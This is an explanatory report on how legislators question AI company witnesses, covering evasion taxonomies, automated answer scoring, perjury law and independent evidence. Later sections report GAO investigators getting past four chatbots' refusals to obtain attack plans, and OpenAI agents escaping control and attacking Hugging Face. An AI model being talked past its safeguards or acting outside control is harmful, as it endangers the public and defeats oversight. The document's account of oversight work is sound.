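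The criticism is stronger on jobs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly predicted that AI could automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. According to Mowshowitz, when members asked about workers, Clark talked about collecting data and adjusting policy and did not repeat the prediction. A member could have read it out and asked whether Clark agreed, without hostility and in about 20 seconds.

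The tone of hearings may be changing. In October 2026, all 51 members of the New York City Council took part in a hearing where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google faced pointed questions (Ishtiaque, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Face Tough Questions*). If each member had taken five minutes, the questions would have lasted four and a quarter hours. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee is preparing hearings after government investigators got the four most-used AI platforms to draft plans for a terrorist attack. Grandstanding may be a greater risk than deference in hearings like these.

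### A useful exchange and a wasted one

Soon after Altman called prior approval disastrous, Senator Brian Schatz continued with the previous member's subject, which the hearing format discourages. He pointed out that even his own side was not proposing European-style approval, then asked Altman, "Are you saying that self-regulation is sufficient at the current moment?"

Altman said no. He thought "some policy is good" but had become more afraid that it could go too far. He had been attacking an extreme proposal, and Schatz's short question got him to admit that the industry needed some rules. The obvious next question was which rules, but Schatz moved on to labels for AI-generated content. Later in the same turn, he gave Altman and Microsoft's president 15 seconds each for "some cheerleading" about AI in public services. The exchange was still useful because company lobbyists can't cite Altman's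 testimony as support for having no rules.

Klobuchar's question about false statements by AI models was better prepared but drew a less informative answer. She cited a *New York Times* report that the problem was getting worse in newer systems, and asked what standards or metrics OpenAI used to judge its training data and its models' answers. Altman named no metric. He replied that the problem was getting much better, that the models now cited sources and that users were smart enough to know when to rely on them. Klobuchar said "I know we'll be watching that" and turned to deepfakes.

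Altman had contradicted a newspaper report, and a test score might have helped her decide which was right. She could have asked in ten seconds, "Which test do you use, and what did your last two models score?" If Altman didn't know, she could have asked him to send the scores by a certain date. At the end of her turn she said she would put other questions in writing, but Altman had already given his reassuring answer in public.

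### What a record of changing answers is worth

Altman and OpenAI have continued to revise their position since 2025, mostly outside hearings. In June 2026, Altman urged Congress to pay for government testing and to reject approvals before release (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, 2026). In July, he told reporters that he supported federal legislation (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, 2026). By September, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026).

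| Date | Setting | Position |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senate hearing | An agency should license powerful AI systems |
| May 2025 | Senate hearing | Prior approval would be "disastrous", but some policy is good |
| June 2026 | Appeal to Congress | No approvals before release, but public money for testing |
| July 2026 | Remarks to reporters | Support for federal legislation |
| September 2026 | Company statement | Mandatory national safety requirements |

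The clearest reversal is between the two hearings. The later statements sound closer to those from 2023, but a company can support mandatory requirements and still oppose any power to stop a release. A senator with this list could ask Altman, "Under the rules you now support, could anyone prevent OpenAI from releasing a model?" Without the list, the senator might take "mandatory" to mean more than OpenAI intends.

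We can't tell from the record why Altman changed his mind. He told Schatz that he had "learned more about how the world works". Mowshowitz guesses that he was representing his business and adapting to the political mood under a new president. Both could be true, and people ought to change their minds when they learn something. But when a witness says he has learned something, it is reasonable to ask him exactly what. Waxman had prepared for that kind of exchange with Greenspan by collecting his testimony from 1994, 1997 and 2002.

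Congress also has to want to use the record, because legislators who don't intend to write a law have little use for an executive's promise to support one. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that in September 2026 technology executives were calling for regulation, while President Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act.

Legislators can follow up on a witness's dates and deadlines more easily than on general positions. Clark told the House committee in June 2025 that standard tests for national security risks should ideally exist within a year, before powerful AI arrived. That year is over, and the period in which he thought such AI might arrive has begun. Committee members can now ask Anthropic which of those tests exist, who designed them and which of its models have been tested with them.

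## Telling an answer from an evasion

Suppose a committee asks Anthropic which national security tests now exist, and the witness replies that the company has worked closely with the government on testing. The reply is on topic and may well be true, but it doesn't name a test. Members have to notice the omission while the witness is still talking. Researchers have classified such replies for decades, and some of their categories are simple enough to use in a hearing.

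### Nine kinds of reply

*I Never Said That* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024) sorts replies by how many ways a listener can interpret them. A clear reply allows only one interpretation. An ambivalent reply looks like a valid answer but allows several. In a clear non-reply, the speaker openly fails to give the information. The scheme, now known as CLARITY after a contest that uses it, subdivides these three groups using nine labels.

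The table applies the labels to invented replies to one question for an AI company: "When did you tell the companies whose systems your model broke into?" The last column shows how often each label occurred in four US presidents' replies to questions.

| Group | Label | Invented reply | Presidents' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "We told all three on 14 May." | 31% |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "All three joined our emergency call on 14 May." | 14% |
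| Ambivalent | General | "As soon as was practical." | 11% |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "We told the largest one on 14 May." | 2% |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Our new model is the safest we have built." | 20% |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "Telling customers quickly matters, which is why we now have a team for it." | 11% |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I can't discuss that during a police investigation." | 4% |
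| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "I don't know the date." | 3% |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Do you mean the first warning or the full report?" | 3% |

Some ambivalent replies are not evasions. An implicit reply contains the information if the listener can work it out, and a partial reply contains some of it. Dodging, deflection and most general replies are evasions. These evasions cause a committee more trouble than open non-replies, because a member who hears "I don't know the date" at least knows that the date is missing.

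Thomas and colleagues took 3,445 questions and replies from 287 interviews between 2006 and 2023. ChatGPT split multi-part questions into single ones, and three trained people checked the splits and labelled the replies under an expert's supervision. They judged the wording, not the speaker's motives, because a vague reply can seem evasive to one listener and merely indirect to another.

Presidents gave explicit replies to single questions much more often than to parts of a longer one. This fits the advice to ask for one thing at a time, although reporters may have saved their longer questions for harder subjects.

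Staff can apply the scheme by writing down before the hearing what a complete answer must contain. For the question in the table, that is one date for each company. A member with this list can tell that "as soon as was practical" supplies none of the dates, even if the witness keeps talking.

### From television interviews to parliaments

The nine labels condense much longer lists. In 1993 Peter Bull and Kate Mayer studied eight televised political interviews and described 30 ways of not replying to a question. (Bull later revised the list, and some accounts give 35.) Politicians attacked the question or the interviewer, made a political point, repeated an earlier answer or said that they had already replied. In 2003 Bull compared five studies and found that politicians gave clear replies to 39–46% of questions in television interviews and other people to 70–89%, though politicians probably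 also get harder questions.

Parameswary Rasiah adapted this research to parliament by studying how Australian ministers answered questions about the Iraq war. Radovanović (2020), in *Evasion in Serbian Parliamentary Questions*, sets out her framework, which grades evasions by how far they move from the question:

- In a full evasion, the minister neither answers the question nor acknowledges it.
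- In a substantial evasion, the minister changes the topic significantly.
- In a medium evasion, the minister stays on the topic but does something other than what the question required.
- In a subtle evasion, the minister changes the terms of the question so slightly that the reply sounds like an answer.

One of Rasiah's examples shows that an evasion can stay close to the question. An Australian MP asked whether Prime Minister John Howard would tell President Bush that Australia would take no part in military action against Iraq without a second UN resolution. The acting prime minister replied that Howard would express Australia's "strong preference" for a new resolution. This did not answer the question, because a government can prefer a resolution and still go to war without one.

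Rasiah also classed some replies as intermediate, between answers and evasions, to be fair to ministers. A minister who rejects a false claim in a question has not necessarily evaded it. Radovanović used a version of this framework on 103 questions in Serbia's parliament in 2017 and 2018. Ministers answered 42, evaded 39 and gave intermediate replies to 22.

These proportions depend heavily on the rules for sorting replies. Bull and Mayer counted an attack on the question as a failure to reply, while Radovanović counted a challenge to the question's premise as intermediate. She also counted "I don't know, but I'll find out" as intermediate, though it would be a clear non-reply under the CLARITY scheme. Two studies may therefore report different evasion rates because they used different rules.

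### Judging the question and the answer together

An official can answer every question fully if nobody asks a difficult one, so Maricut-Akbik (2020), in *Q&A in legislative oversight*, classifies the questions as well as the replies. She treats a question as weaker if the legislator asks for information or the reasons behind a decision, and as stronger if the legislator calls for changing a decision or punishing someone. Requests for an opinion on future policy fall outside oversight.

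Maricut-Akbik then sorts the replies into explicit, intermediate and failed ones. An official who says "No, we will keep the rule, and here is why" has replied explicitly, even though the legislator did not get what they wanted. In 2011 the British MP Andrea Leadsom challenged the governor of the Bank of England, Mervyn King, about how far the Bank's own board had reviewed its handling of the financial crisis. King replied that her committee was already conducting "a permanent standing public inquiry" into the crisis, which Maricut-Akbik counts as an evasion by flattery.

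Combining the strength of the question with the type of response gives six possible situations, which she names as follows.

| | The official promises a change | The official explains or defends | The official evades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger question | Full control | Answerability | Drift |
| Weaker question | Voluntary accountability | Transparency | Lack of control |

The third step is to record what the legislator does next. Silence after a reply is hard to interpret, since the legislator may be satisfied, have lost interest or have given up.

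### The European Central Bank

Maricut-Akbik tested the method on the European Parliament's questioning of the European Central Bank about its supervision of banks. The case resembles the questioning of an AI company in several ways. The Parliament did not give the bank this task and cannot change the bank's powers alone. The bank knows far more about the subject than the Parliament does, and the law stops it from revealing much of what it knows. Unlike a company, the bank must answer members' letters within five weeks, and its supervisory chair must attend regular hearings.

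She coded 706 questions from 13 hearings and 283 letters between October 2013 and April 2018. The bank gave explicit replies to 429 of them, or 61%. But 111 questions only asked for its views on policy, and it answered 94 of these in full. Without them, the share of explicit replies falls to 335 of 595, or 56%. (Maricut-Akbik gives a figure of 47%, which leaves the policy questions out of the replies but keeps them in the total.)

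Another 204 replies were intermediate. In 95 of them, the bank said somebody else was responsible for the matter, such as a national regulator. Officials sometimes say this to shift blame, but members could have avoided many such replies by finding out who was responsible before asking. An AI company might similarly refer a committee to the cloud provider that ran its servers or the contractor that ran its tests. The committee would need to know who controlled what to tell whether the company was evading the question.

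The remaining 73 replies did not answer at all, and 40 of them were evasions. Evasions were more common in hearings, where members often asked several questions in a five-minute turn and the bank's representative used the time to answer one. Members also followed up more often in hearings than in letters.

Secrecy was a harder problem. In 278 questions, members asked about decisions on particular banks or called for more openness about them. The central bank argued that early news of a bank's difficulties could cause a panic, and that banks would share less information with a supervisor that disclosed it. In 31 replies, it invoked secrecy and then explained how it generally handled such cases. An AI company could answer a question about an unfixed security flaw in the same way. Such a reply may sound helpful but be what Maricut-Akbik calls "substantively empty".

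Rephrasing the question does not help if the law forbids the answer. Unless legislators change the law or see the material in confidence, they can ask only for related facts that are not secret, such as how many banks failed an inspection.

Maricut-Akbik placed the relationship under "transparency", because members mostly asked weaker questions and the bank mostly explained itself. The main exception was the bank's 2017 guidance on bad loans. Members thought it went beyond the bank's powers, and almost all their repeated demands for a change concerned it. Her verdict seems reasonable, but it involves some judgement, since she doesn't say how many evasions would turn "transparency" into "lack of control".

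### Measuring relevance by computer

Two people can code 706 exchanges by hand, but Canadian ministers answer about that many in a month of sittings. Alvarez and Morrier (2024) therefore developed an automatic measure in *Measuring the Quality of Answers in Political Q&As with Large Language Models*. They reasoned that someone who has read a question should be able to pick out the answer it received from a set of other answers. This is harder if the minister ignored the details of the question and gave a speech about the government's achievements that would fit many others.

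The measure works in five steps:

1. A language model converts each question and each answer into a long list of numbers, known as an embedding. Texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions.
2. The program compares a question *x* with an answer *y* by their cosine similarity, cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*) / (|*x*| |*y*|). The result is 1 if the lists point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
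3. During training, the model receives a batch of questions and all their answers. For each question, it calculates a probability that each answer in the batch is the real one.
4. The training process adjusts the model to give the real answers higher probabilities.
5. Once training is over, the score of an exchange is the cosine similarity between the question and the answer the minister actually gave.

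Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how the second step works. If the question's list is (3, 4) and the answer's is (4, 3), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 24. Each list is a vector of length 5, so dividing 24 by 5 × 5 gives a similarity of 0.96. An answer at (4, −3) would score 0.

The probability in the third step comes from this formula:

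P(y_i | x_i) = exp(α cos(x_i, y_i)) / Σ_j exp(α cos(x_i, y_j))

Here x_i is the question, y_i is its real answer, and the sum runs over every answer y_j in the batch. The constant α sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the probability.

Suppose an MP asks what a bridge cost, α is 10 and the batch contains three answers. The minister's real answer has a similarity of 0.6 to the question, while the other two, which belong to other questions, have 0.4 and 0.1. The probability of the real answer is

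e^6 / (e^6 + e^4 + e^1) = 403.4 / 460.7 ≈ 0.88.

If the minister had talked about jobs and the similarity was only 0.3, the probability would be

e^3 / (e^3 + e^4 + e^1) = 20.1 / 77.4 ≈ 0.26.

Training minimises the average of −log P, which is 0.13 for the first answer and 1.35 for the second. The probability is used only in training, so the two answers' final scores would be 0.6 and 0.3.

The method is cheap because nobody has to label any answers. Alvarez and Morrier started with a model trained on 215 million questions and answers, mostly from online forums. They trained it further on 5% of the Canadian exchanges to adapt it to how politicians talk, and used 1% to adjust the settings. They then scored the other 94%.

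### What 58,343 Canadian exchanges showed

The exchanges come from Question Period in Canada's House of Commons between 2006 and 2021, where each question and each answer can last up to 35 seconds. The average score was 0.539, far above the scores for questions paired with random answers. Alvarez and Morrier conclude that most answers were at least moderately relevant. They acknowledge that this is a low standard, but the finding counts against the view that ministers simply ignore the questions.

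The researchers labelled 500 exchanges by hand to check the measure. Full replies scored 0.627 on average, intermediate ones 0.545 and failures to reply 0.433. These averages are in the right order, but the gaps between them are small compared with the range of individual scores, which run from about −0.16 to 0.95. The measure is therefore useful for comparing thousands of answers to one party with thousands to another, but it is weak evidence that a particular minister evaded a particular question.

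MPs from the governing party got much more relevant answers than anyone else, which is unsurprising because ministers' aides often arrange these questions in advance. Smaller opposition parties generally got more relevant answers than the official opposition, the largest party outside government. Parties with views closer to the government's also got more relevant answers. The left-wing New Democrats got especially relevant answers from Liberal governments, particularly when a minority Liberal government needed their votes.

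Alvarez and Morrier had also expected minority governments to give better answers in general, because they need opposition support to survive. The evidence was mixed. Liberal ministers' answers became more relevant when their party lost its majority, but Conservative ministers' answers became more relevant when their party gained one.

None of this proves that ministers treat the parties differently. The official opposition hopes to replace the government, so it may ask more hostile questions, which are harder to answer directly. A fair test would have members of different parties ask ministers the same question.

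The measure also does not assess whether an answer is true or contains anything new. In the exchange with the highest score, 0.954, a government MP learned little from the reply. The MP had said that injured veterans might receive an average of $4,000 to $6,000 a month and asked for an update on their benefits. The reply repeated the figure, added that some veterans received more than $10,000 and criticised the opposition.

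Subtle evasions probably score too well for the same reason. Alvarez and Morrier argue that a pure evasion will tend to leave the topic and so get a low score, which is true of ministers who change the subject. But the acting prime minister's reply about a "strong preference" for a UN resolution used nearly the same words as the question, so a model that scores replies on related meaning would be unlikely to rate it low. Alvarez and Morrier accept that relevance is necessary for a good answer but not sufficient, so the measure may overestimate quality.

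### How often people and machines disagree

Even trained people often disagree about whether a reply is clear. Thomas and colleagues had three people label the same 317 exchanges and measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e). P is how often two of them agreed, and P_e is how often they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

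Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.644 for the three groups and 0.48 for the nine labels. If the labels were as common in this sample as in the whole dataset, two people chose the same group about 80% of the time and the same label a little under 60% of the time. They hardly ever confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply. They mostly disagreed about ambivalent replies, for example over whether a vague statement implied an answer or was merely general.

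SemEval, a yearly contest for language-processing systems, used the scheme for a competition on political evasion. Teams submitted their results in January 2026, according to the timetable on SemEval's *CLARITY* website. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports how the systems did on 237 new exchanges from presidential interviews.

The contest organisers scored each label by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's uses of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The organisers averaged F1 over all the labels, so a rare label counted as much as a common one. They accepted a system's choice if it matched any human judge's, which made the scoring fairly generous.

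A team called TeleAI won both parts, scoring 0.89 on the three groups and 0.68 on the nine labels. The next-best scores were 0.85 and 0.61. The organisers' reference system scored 0.82 and 0.57 after a revision reported in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tran Tan and Dinh Thien, 2026). Only six of 41 teams clearly beat it on the groups, and seven of 33 on the labels.

TeleAI's system first looked for the three kinds of open non-reply and rechecked uncertain cases. It then sorted all other answers into the remaining six labels and used each label to determine the group. Members can follow the same order in a hearing, first considering whether the witness has openly declined to answer and, if not, which part of the requested information is still missing.

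Tran Tan and Dinh Thien's results show where a typical good system fails. In their own test on 308 exchanges, it found every request for clarification and most claims of ignorance. When it labelled a reply as dodging, it was right 83% of the time, but it found only 19% of the dodges (an F1 of 0.30). It also labelled 42% of implicit replies as explicit, apparently because it treated replies on the right topic as direct answers. A committee would need the most help with these disguised cases.

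Turk, Miquet-Westphal and Kosseim (2026) combined three language models in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* and scored 0.80 and 0.59. Their system's errors were mostly between clear and ambivalent replies, and *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes the same problem. People also disagree about which replies are clear and which are ambivalent, so some of these errors may reflect replies that can be read either way.

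The systems are almost a year old, and today's models would probably score higher. But better models cannot settle cases on which careful people disagree. All the test exchanges were between presidents and journalists, so the scores may not be the same for an engineer's testimony to a committee or a letter drafted by a company's lawyers.

A committee could still run a long transcript through such a system to find replies that staff should read first. Staff would also have to read the replies it did not flag, since it may miss most evasions. The committee should not publish the result as a witness's "evasion rate". The contest's organisers also warn against using a system's output on its own as evidence about a politician.

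### Replies from technology companies

Technology companies publish a great deal about their products, so their witnesses can often respond to a question by pointing to a document. The response is a real answer if the document contains the facts requested and the witness says where. It is a partial answer if the document contains only some of those facts, and a deflection if it contains none. The listener usually cannot tell which until someone has read the document, and the hearing may be over by then. The British Foreign Office's references to earlier answers caused the same difficulty.

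A Canadian exchange shows that such a reply can also be partly fair. An opposition MP accused the finance minister of paying a friend $200,000 for a 20-page speech and asked why the minister did not resign. The minister replied that two people had worked for several months on policy and communications, and that the MP had not bothered to read the published documents. The reply received one of the five lowest scores on Alvarez and Morrier's measure. The minister ignored the demand to resign, but he disputed the claim behind it, and the MP could have checked the documents.

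Several other replies are common enough for a member to prepare a follow-up in advance.

| Reply | What is missing | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| "That is in our published safety report." | Whether the report contains the fact | "On which page, and what does it say?" |
| "We follow industry best practice." | The standard, and who checked | "Which standard, and who outside the company tested you against it?" |
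| "We have no evidence that anyone was harmed." | Whether the company looked | "What did you check, and for which dates?" |
| "We can't discuss that for security reasons." | Which part is sensitive | "Would the date help an attacker?" |
| "I'll have to get back to you." | A deadline | "Will we have it by Friday week?" |

The first of these follow-ups would also suit the companies' written replies about their 2026 security incidents.

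Australia's Senate met several of these problems in 2024. In March it set up a select committee on the adoption of AI, chaired by the Labor senator Tony Sheldon. Members wanted to know what data about Australians the large technology companies had used to train their models. Amazon would not say how it had used data from Alexa speakers, Kindle e-readers and Audible audiobooks, and Google would not say which user data it had used. Sheldon later compared the companies' testimony to a cheap magic trick.

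The committee's final report, in November 2024, recommended a law on high-risk uses of AI that would cover general-purpose models. It also recommended making developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The second proposal was a sensible response to evasion, because a company legally required to publish the information could no longer avoid the subject with a vague answer at a hearing.

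The committee got its clearest admission from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. At a hearing in September 2024, Sheldon asked Melinda Claybaugh, the company's privacy director, whether it had used Australians' posts from as far back as 2007 to train its AI. She said it had not. David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, then told her that Meta had taken every public photo and text since 2007 unless the user had set the post to private, and she agreed.

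Claybaugh's first reply counts as explicit under the CLARITY scheme because "no" allows only one interpretation. An automated relevance measure would not have flagged it either. Shoebridge got a different answer because he knew enough about the privacy settings to put the exception into his question.

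## Checking answers against independent evidence

Claybaugh's first answer to the Australian senators was clear but wrong, and Shoebridge could correct it because Facebook's privacy settings are public knowledge. If she had given the same "no" about a test inside Meta, the senators would not have known enough to object. Witnesses can give false answers without lying, because they may misunderstand a question or repeat a colleague's mistake. To check whether an answer is true, a committee needs evidence that the witness doesn't control.

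### Penalties for false answers

A person who tells Congress something relevant under oath that they do not believe commits perjury, which carries up to five years in prison. A separate law sets the same maximum for false statements made without an oath, including written ones. Outside administrative matters, that law covers only investigations under the authority of a committee or another congressional body. Representative Casar and his colleagues wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic without a committee's authority, so a company that sent them a false reply might not commit a crime under that law.

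Perjury law also allows some evasive answers. At a bankruptcy hearing in 1966, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had held one for about six months. This was true, but he had also held a personal account for nearly five years. In 1973 the Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true and the lawyer should have pressed him.

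Prosecutors rarely use these laws. In *The Perjury Paradox* (2007), P. J. Meitl counted only six people convicted of perjury or related offences before Congress since the 1940s. A few more have been convicted since, including Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen, who admitted in 2018 that he had lied to two committees about a planned tower in Moscow. The Justice Department never charged James Clapper over his answer on surveillance. A jury convicted Trump's associate Roger Stone of lying to a House committee, but Trump commuted his sentence and later pardoned him.

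Prosecutors also have to prove what a witness believed. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies swore to a House subcommittee that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The Justice Department investigated but never charged them with perjury.

In Britain, misleading the House of Commons can be a contempt, and the Ministerial Code expects ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament to offer their resignation. The prime minister decides whether to enforce the code. Amber Rudd, then home secretary, told a committee on 25 April 2018 that her department had no targets for removing illegal immigrants. An inspector's report had mentioned such targets, and the *Guardian* then published a leaked memo about them. She resigned four days after the hearing, saying she had misled the committee inadvertently. Without the report and the memo, her answer would probably have gone uncorrected.

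Private witnesses risk even less. In 2016 the Commons found that two former *News of the World* executives had misled a committee seven years earlier about phone hacking at the newspaper, and formally admonished them. An admonishment is unlikely to worry an AI executive much. The American penalties are more frightening, but they too depend on someone finding evidence that contradicts the testimony.

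### Auditors and inspectors general

An audit body can examine an agency's records instead of relying on the agency's summary. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently disclosed its uses of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*. A legislator who only asked the agency for its list could have received an incomplete one without knowing it.

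Inspectors general work inside the departments they examine, so they can see how staff behave. The Department of Veterans Affairs' Office of Inspector General reviewed the AI chat tools that staff use (VA OIG, 2026). It counted 10,997 active users of one internal discussion site about AI over 90 days. It also found that the department gave clinicians general training but did not centrally evaluate the prompts they used. A minister or secretary asked about this at a hearing could easily describe the training and omit the lack of central evaluation.

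Federal law gives GAO a right to see agencies' records, but no general right to see those of private companies. In an earlier review of generative AI, GAO interviewed developers and read their public documents. It relied heavily on what the companies chose to tell it, much as a committee does. An auditor can avoid this reliance by testing a product the company sells to the public.

### GAO's test of four chatbots

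Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that threaten national security and the economy. As a minority senator, she could not have called a hearing herself. GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling their developers. It released the results on 18 November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*.

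The investigators used two scenarios, an attack meant to kill many people and an attack meant to do economic damage, and tried each on two of the chatbots. All four chatbots produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Each one refused, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and concluded that the plans were feasible. The plans contained errors, including roads in the wrong place in one of them, according to Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.

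GAO withheld the prompts and the dangerous details, and did not say which chatbot had produced which plan. It acknowledged that the information was not new, but said the chatbots combined it in hours rather than weeks or months. Its four tests can't measure the time saved, because nobody attempted the same task with only a search engine. They also can't show how often such attempts succeed or which chatbot is safest. But they show that each company's safeguards could fail, which is enough to contradict any witness who said they couldn't.

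The companies mostly replied that their products had improved since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful material by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify the findings. It also objected to GAO's comparison between the models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). That objection is fair, because GAO did not give all four chatbots the same task. GAO could help each company verify the findings by showing it the transcripts from its own chatbot in confidence.

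One company reviewed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. It said that a third had produced harmless answers, another third had produced refusals, and others had produced suggestions for something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators had still got the information they wanted.

Both accounts can be true, because the company was counting prompts and GAO was counting completed plans. Suppose safeguards stop 99% of harmful prompts, and someone sends 100 of them, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the person has about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from each refusal, and one success may not complete a plan. Still, a legislator who hears that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests should ask how often a persistent person gets what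 they want.

Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee in the new Congress, and she has said one of its first hearings, in January 2027, will deal with AI risks. By then the tests will be more than six months old, and the companies can say they have replaced the models. Her staff could ask GAO to repeat the tests on current models before the hearing. The senators could then compare the results with the companies' claim that their products have improved.

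### Whistleblowers

GAO could not have tested a model that a company keeps for its own researchers, or found out that a manager had ignored a warning, but an employee may know about both.

In August 2021, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked Facebook for its research on how its products affected young people's mental health. Facebook did not include its own studies in its reply, and said it was "not aware of a consensus" about how much screen time was too much. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied internal documents that included research on teenagers and Instagram. The *Wall Street Journal* published findings from them in September, and she testified to the senators' subcommittee in October. The senators learned from her documents what Facebook had left out of its reply.

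Whistleblowers choose what to copy and who receives it, so their evidence can be as selective as a company's. A committee should ask them for the surrounding documents and give the company a chance to respond. Employees who come forward also take a considerable risk. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, under which they could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it.

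California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, protects employees who report serious dangers if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but does not name the state legislature as a recipient. An older California law protects employees who testify at a public body's hearing, but only if their testimony is about suspected breaches of the law. An employee who wanted to tell state legislators about a reckless but legal test would therefore need legal advice first.

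### Documents from lawsuits

People who sue a company can usually demand its internal documents and question its staff under oath. Their lawyers can pursue one subject for hours, and a judge can punish those who refuse to comply. This often reveals more than a hearing does, but it depends on somebody having a reason to sue.

The tobacco companies' files eventually showed how much their executives had left out of their testimony. In a 1963 memo, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer had called nicotine an addictive drug and said the company's business was selling it. A former law firm worker leaked the memo, and Congress had it within months of the 1994 hearing. Minnesota's lawsuit against the industry later produced more than 30 million pages. The state settled in 1998, four years after the hearing, so most of the documents came too late for members to use when they questioned the executives.

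AI companies have had to produce internal evidence too. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified that he had sent board members a 52-page memo accusing Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. This was a colleague's accusation during a boardroom fight, and no court has endorsed it. But Altman had testified to Congress several months before the board briefly dismissed him in 2023, and his questioners could not have known what his colleagues would say about him.

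The judge and the parties control access to such material. Courts often seal commercially sensitive documents, and a settlement can end a case before they become public. A committee can ask the judge to unseal documents or, if it has the power, subpoena the company for its own copies.

### Regulators and attorneys general

A regulator can demand records without waiting for a lawsuit or a committee vote. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 to produce documents about safety incidents, as Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and also covered safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to an unnamed Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency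 then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The law keeps most of what the FTC collects in such an investigation from the public, but it does not stop the agency from giving the material to a congressional committee. The agency must tell the company if a committee asks for confidential material. A committee could therefore read the companies' answers to the FTC before questioning them and look for differences between the two sets of answers, but an individual member cannot get the material this way.

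State attorneys general, who enforce state law, have similar powers. California's Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September for more details about the security of its models, as Duball describes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued the company on 16 November.

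During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports.

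A complaint gives only one side's case, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. The 27 could, for example, exclude agents that never reached anyone else's systems. But the gap lets a legislator ask OpenAI a precise question: "Which of the more than 80 incidents are not among the 27, and who decided not to disclose them?"

A subpoena does not guarantee a full answer either. California alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoena with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. If the allegation is true, OpenAI deflected the state's investigators much as witnesses deflect legislators, but Attorney General Rob Bonta can now ask a judge to order OpenAI to disclose more.

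Some government testers have better access but less power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office, has evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release since 2024. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Its officials may know things about a model that no outside auditor could find out. But the centre works under agreements with the companies, and at that time no statute had established it, so either side could end the arrangement. Private research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, which investigated some of the 2026 incidents, also depend on what the companies let them see.

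### Reports and audits required by state law

A legislature can avoid some of these problems by requiring companies to report regularly. Three states have passed such laws for large frontier developers.

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
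| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's and, from 2028, a yearly independent audit |

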